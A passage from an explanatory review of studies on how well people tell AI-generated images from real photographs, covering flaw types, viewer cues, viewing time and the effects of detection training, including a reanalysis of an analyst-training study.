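| Functional | Objects that could not work, odd ways of holding things, garbled text | A guitar with slack strings |
| Physical | Impossible shadows, reflections or perspective | A mirror image facing the wrong way |
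| Sociocultural | Scenes that are unlikely in the culture or period shown | Two Japanese businessmen hugging at work |

Some of these flaws are better evidence than others that an image is AI-generated. No camera would record a backpack strap that merges into a denim jacket, another of the team's functional examples. But a fish-eye lens can bend straight lines, retouching can make real skin look waxy, and real people sometimes behave unexpectedly.

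### What viewers notice

The Northwestern website invited visitors who thought an image was AI-generated to explain why, and they left 34,675 comments. The researchers used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to sort the comments by theme. They themselves also looked for flaws in the 218 AI-generated images that fewer than 80% of viewers had correctly identified.

| Kind of flaw | Share of comments mentioning it | Share of the harder images containing it |
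|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | 61% | 51.4% |
| Stylistic | 30% | 39.0% |
| Functional | 21% | 58.7% |
| Physical | 15% | 9.2% |
| Sociocultural | 4% | 5.5% |

Functional flaws were the most common flaws in the harder images, but only about a fifth of comments mentioned them. Viewers may therefore be overlooking faults in objects while they check hands and faces.

The gap is only suggestive, because the comments covered a wider set of images. An obviously deformed hand would attract many comments about anatomy, but most viewers would recognize the image as AI-generated, so it would not be among the 218 harder ones. The researchers also knew that every image they inspected was AI-generated, which probably helped them find small faults.

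In *AI-Generated Images*, Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to mark one or two suspicious points in AI-generated images from a set of 52. When a picture included a person, about 70% of responses were on that person, usually on the face or hands, and participants marked the background less often. A faulty object beside or behind the subject would therefore get less attention.

*Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review, found no consistent difference between people's eye movements when they view AI-generated content and when they view real content. In one experiment it covers, eye movements depended more consistently on whether people had been told to expect synthetic faces than on whether the faces were real.

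Högemann and colleagues found 576 mentions of cues in participants' comments on AI-generated pictures without people, which showed landscapes, buildings and interiors. Of these mentions, 190 concerned style, and more than half of those were about texture. Another 178 concerned semantics and logic, meaning things that made no sense in the scene, including 82 about plants. Participants mentioned physics 82 times, mostly light and shadow, and geometry 78 times. The other 48 mentions were gut feelings.

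Comments on images from FLUX.1-dev, the generator whose images were hardest to detect in that survey, often described them as too perfect or faintly unnatural. Högemann and colleagues take this as a sign that people are moving from spotting specific errors to relying on instinct, but the 35 comments on these images are weak evidence for a general shift. There were so few mainly because participants rarely called the images AI-generated. When they did, they left about 23 comments per 100 images, compared with about 29 for the other four generators.

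In HPBench, problems with detail made up 28% of the reasons participants gave, smoothness 17% and intuition 14%. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, which used newer generators, participants also cited the overall look more often than particular features. Among those unaffected by a fault in the online form, 64% said they had used a painting-like or artificial quality and 61% skin or fabric texture, but only 35% the eyes.

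### Cues that mislead

A cue that people mention often is not necessarily useful. If people complain of smoothness as often with real photographs as with AI-generated images, smoothness does not help them tell the two apart. Lu and colleagues counted reasons only when participants had correctly identified an AI-generated image. Their counts leave out participants' reasons for the roughly 830 times they called a real photograph AI-generated. Högemann and colleagues likewise analysed only comments on AI-generated images.

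Cues can mislead people badly. The hardest image in Microsoft's quiz is a real photograph of US troops in Afghanistan. It has unusual light and colours, and the helicopter's rotor blades seem frozen because, as Roca and colleagues explain, the shutter speed was fast. A player who expected the blades to blur could easily have taken this for a violation of physics.

Only three of the more than 1,000 images in the quiz had a success rate below 20%, and all three were real photographs from the US National Archives. Roca and colleagues suggest that people have learned to associate AI with a polished, studio-like style. This would explain why players rejected some striking photographs and did badly on GAN faces, which look more like amateur snapshots. The team did not test this explanation by varying the style of otherwise similar pictures.

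Real photographs are harder to identify than AI-generated images, even for viewers with good cues. A clear flaw can show that an image is AI-generated, but real photographs rarely contain anything that proves they are real. In the Northwestern experiment, participants classified the easiest AI-generated image correctly 99% of the time, but no real photograph more than 92% of the time.

### Viewing time

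A participant in Högemann and colleagues' study wrote about an AI-generated image, "The longer you look, the more you find." The Northwestern team tested the effect of viewing time by randomly giving visitors to the website 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or unlimited time, for each image after their first five.

| Display time | AI-generated images identified | Real photographs recognised | AI-generated images at or below chance |
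|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | no clear further gain | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | no clear further gain | 17% |
| Unlimited | about 82% | no clear further gain | 17% |

The visitors showed most of their ability after just one second of viewing, when their sensitivity (d') was about 1.2, twice that of the HPBench participants, who had unlimited time. Differences between the images, and perhaps the feedback on the Northwestern website, evidently mattered more than viewing time.

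Beyond five seconds, extra viewing time helped people identify AI-generated images but not real photographs. This may be because viewers use the time to search for flaws. Another 15 seconds may reveal a flaw that shows an image is AI-generated, but searching a real photograph usually reveals nothing, so the viewer learns little.

The paper's results section describes the table's last column as the share of images that viewers identified "below random chance". That is hard to reconcile with the overall average of 72%, because viewers who scored under 50% on 43% of the images would have needed to average almost 90% on the rest. The discussion section instead describes accuracy "consistent with random guessing", which would also include images somewhat above 50%. On either reading, far fewer images fell into this category when viewers had more time. Accuracy on one image rose from 27% at 1 second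 to 70% at 20 seconds.

Images with functional flaws gained the most from extra time. Among the 218 harder images, accuracy on those with functional flaws was 55% at 1 second, compared with 59% for anatomical flaws and 60% for stylistic ones. With unlimited time it rose by 18 points for functional flaws and 11 for each of the other two. (The paper writes these gains as percentages. If they are relative increases, they amount to about 10 points and 6 to 7 points, and the order is the same.)

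Kamali and colleagues explain that functional flaws often appear away from the main subject, and that recognising them takes some familiarity with the object. In one AI-generated picture, the person had no obvious fault, but the tennis racket was asymmetrical with slack strings and the shirt had a glitchy pattern. Only 54% of answers on it were correct. Waxy skin, by contrast, affects a viewer's first impression of the whole picture.

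Pavão also found that slower answers were more accurate, and that participants needed more than ten seconds on average to do meaningfully better than chance. But participants chose how long to look, and those who took longer may have been more careful or more motivated, so it is unclear from this result how much the time itself helped.

### Teaching people what to look for

If viewers overlook useful cues, teaching them the cues might help. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of short training with no training among 1,200 people in the United States. The first gave written tips on the five kinds of flaw that the Northwestern team described, and the second added an example image to each tip. The third turned these examples into a game in which players clicked on the errors. The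 fourth offered ten practice images with the right answers but no tips, and the fifth was a paragraph about how image generators work.

Participants then judged ten AI-generated images and five real ones, covering everyday scenes, portraits and possible disinformation. The final column of this table is the accuracy they would have had on an even mix:

| Training | AI-generated images identified | Real photographs recognised | Average of the two |
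|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 75.9% |
| Tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 77.2% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 73.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 72.1% |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 74.2% |

Tips with example images raised accuracy on AI-generated images by 13 points, and written tips alone raised it by 7.5. The other three kinds of training, including practice with feedback, made no statistically reliable difference. The result for practice with feedback suggests that people learn little from seeing a few right answers unless someone also explains the flaws.

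Much of the 13-point gain came from people being more willing to answer "AI-generated". The group that saw example images also recognised four points fewer real photographs, so its gain on an even mix of real and AI-generated images was about 4.5 points. Its sensitivity (how well it told the two apart) rose from about 1.3 to 1.5, while its bias (c) towards answering "real" fell from about 0.35 to 0.09.

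Geissler and colleagues' results do not establish whether their training made people more sceptical of real images, although they conclude that it did not. Their test of whether any change was smaller than five points was inconclusive for every kind of training. For the group trained with example images, the results are compatible with anything from a rise of about one point in accuracy on real photographs to a fall of about nine.

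Two weeks later, 764 participants judged a new set of images. The group that had seen examples identified 68.4% of the AI-generated ones, compared with 63.5% for the untrained group, a gap that could be due to chance.

The team then repeated the experiment with 561 people, after committing in advance to their hypotheses and analysis. Tips with examples gave more encouraging results this time. People trained this way identified 81.1% of the AI-generated images, compared with 68.5% for untrained people, and both groups recognised real photographs equally well. Two weeks later, the trained group was still about nine points ahead on AI-generated images but three points behind on real ones. The game raised accuracy on AI-generated images by nine points but lowered it on real photographs by almost as much, so it mainly made players more suspicious.

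### Training for intelligence analysts

In a 2026 study, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues tested a 30-minute training session with 32 US government intelligence analysts. An expert showed them 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, explained the five kinds of flaw, and warned them against relying on any single cue. The analysts judged 40 images before the session and 40 afterwards, all from the Northwestern collection.

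They spent an average of 27 seconds on each image but scored only about 70% before the training, slightly less than the Northwestern visitors scored after a one-second look. But the visitors had the advantage of feedback, and the two groups did not see exactly the same images.

The paper's headline result is that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, with a gain of 14 points on real images and only 4 on AI-generated ones. However, these figures do not measure the effect of training. The team had divided the images into two sets. Half the analysts judged set A before the training and set B afterwards, and the other half judged the sets in the opposite order. The effect of training is therefore the difference between trained and untrained analysts on the same set, which can be worked out from the paper's regression table:

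| Images | Set A, untrained | Set A, trained | Set B, untrained | Set B, trained | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 78% | 68% | 73% | 5.5 points |
| Real | 67% | 71% | 61% | 63% | 3 points |
| AI-generated | 78% | 87% | 77% | 84% | 8 points |

The 9 points come from a different calculation. Analysts who started with set B improved from 68% to 78%, a gain of 10 points. Those who started with set A improved from 72% to 73%, a gain of 1 point. The paper subtracts the second gain from the first and reports the difference as the training effect. Both groups had the training, so the subtraction cancels its effect and leaves a difference between the sets. The first group moved from the harder set to the easier one, while the second group moved the other way.

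Other figures in the paper support the smaller estimate. Kamali and colleagues report that sensitivity rose by 0.36, and the percentages in the table imply a rise of just under 0.4. They also report average gains of 9.2, 5.4 and 2.0 points for analysts with no, little and more experience in digital forensics, for a mean of 5.5. They found a slight shift towards answering "AI-generated", whereas a 14-point gain on real images and a 4-point gain on AI-generated ones would have shifted the analysts towards "real".

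The training probably helped, but mostly with recognising AI-generated images. The three-point gain on real photographs is small enough to be due to chance, though there is no sign that the training made the analysts worse at recognising them. The paper also reports a 40-point gain on portraits, but this comes from the same faulty calculation and mostly reflects easier portraits in set A. Some of the 5.5-point gain could also come from practice on the first 40 images, because no group took both tests without training.

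The analysts' comments also changed after the session. The share mentioning anatomy fell from 58% to 44%, while the share mentioning functional flaws rose from 30% to 39% and stylistic flaws from 13% to 20%. Early comments were often as brief as "fingers", whereas one analyst wrote afterwards that "chair seats don't levitate, usually". Only 11 analysts commented both before and after the session, so part of the change may reflect who chose to write. Still, the Northwestern results suggest that paying more attention to objects is useful, because viewers tend to overlook them.
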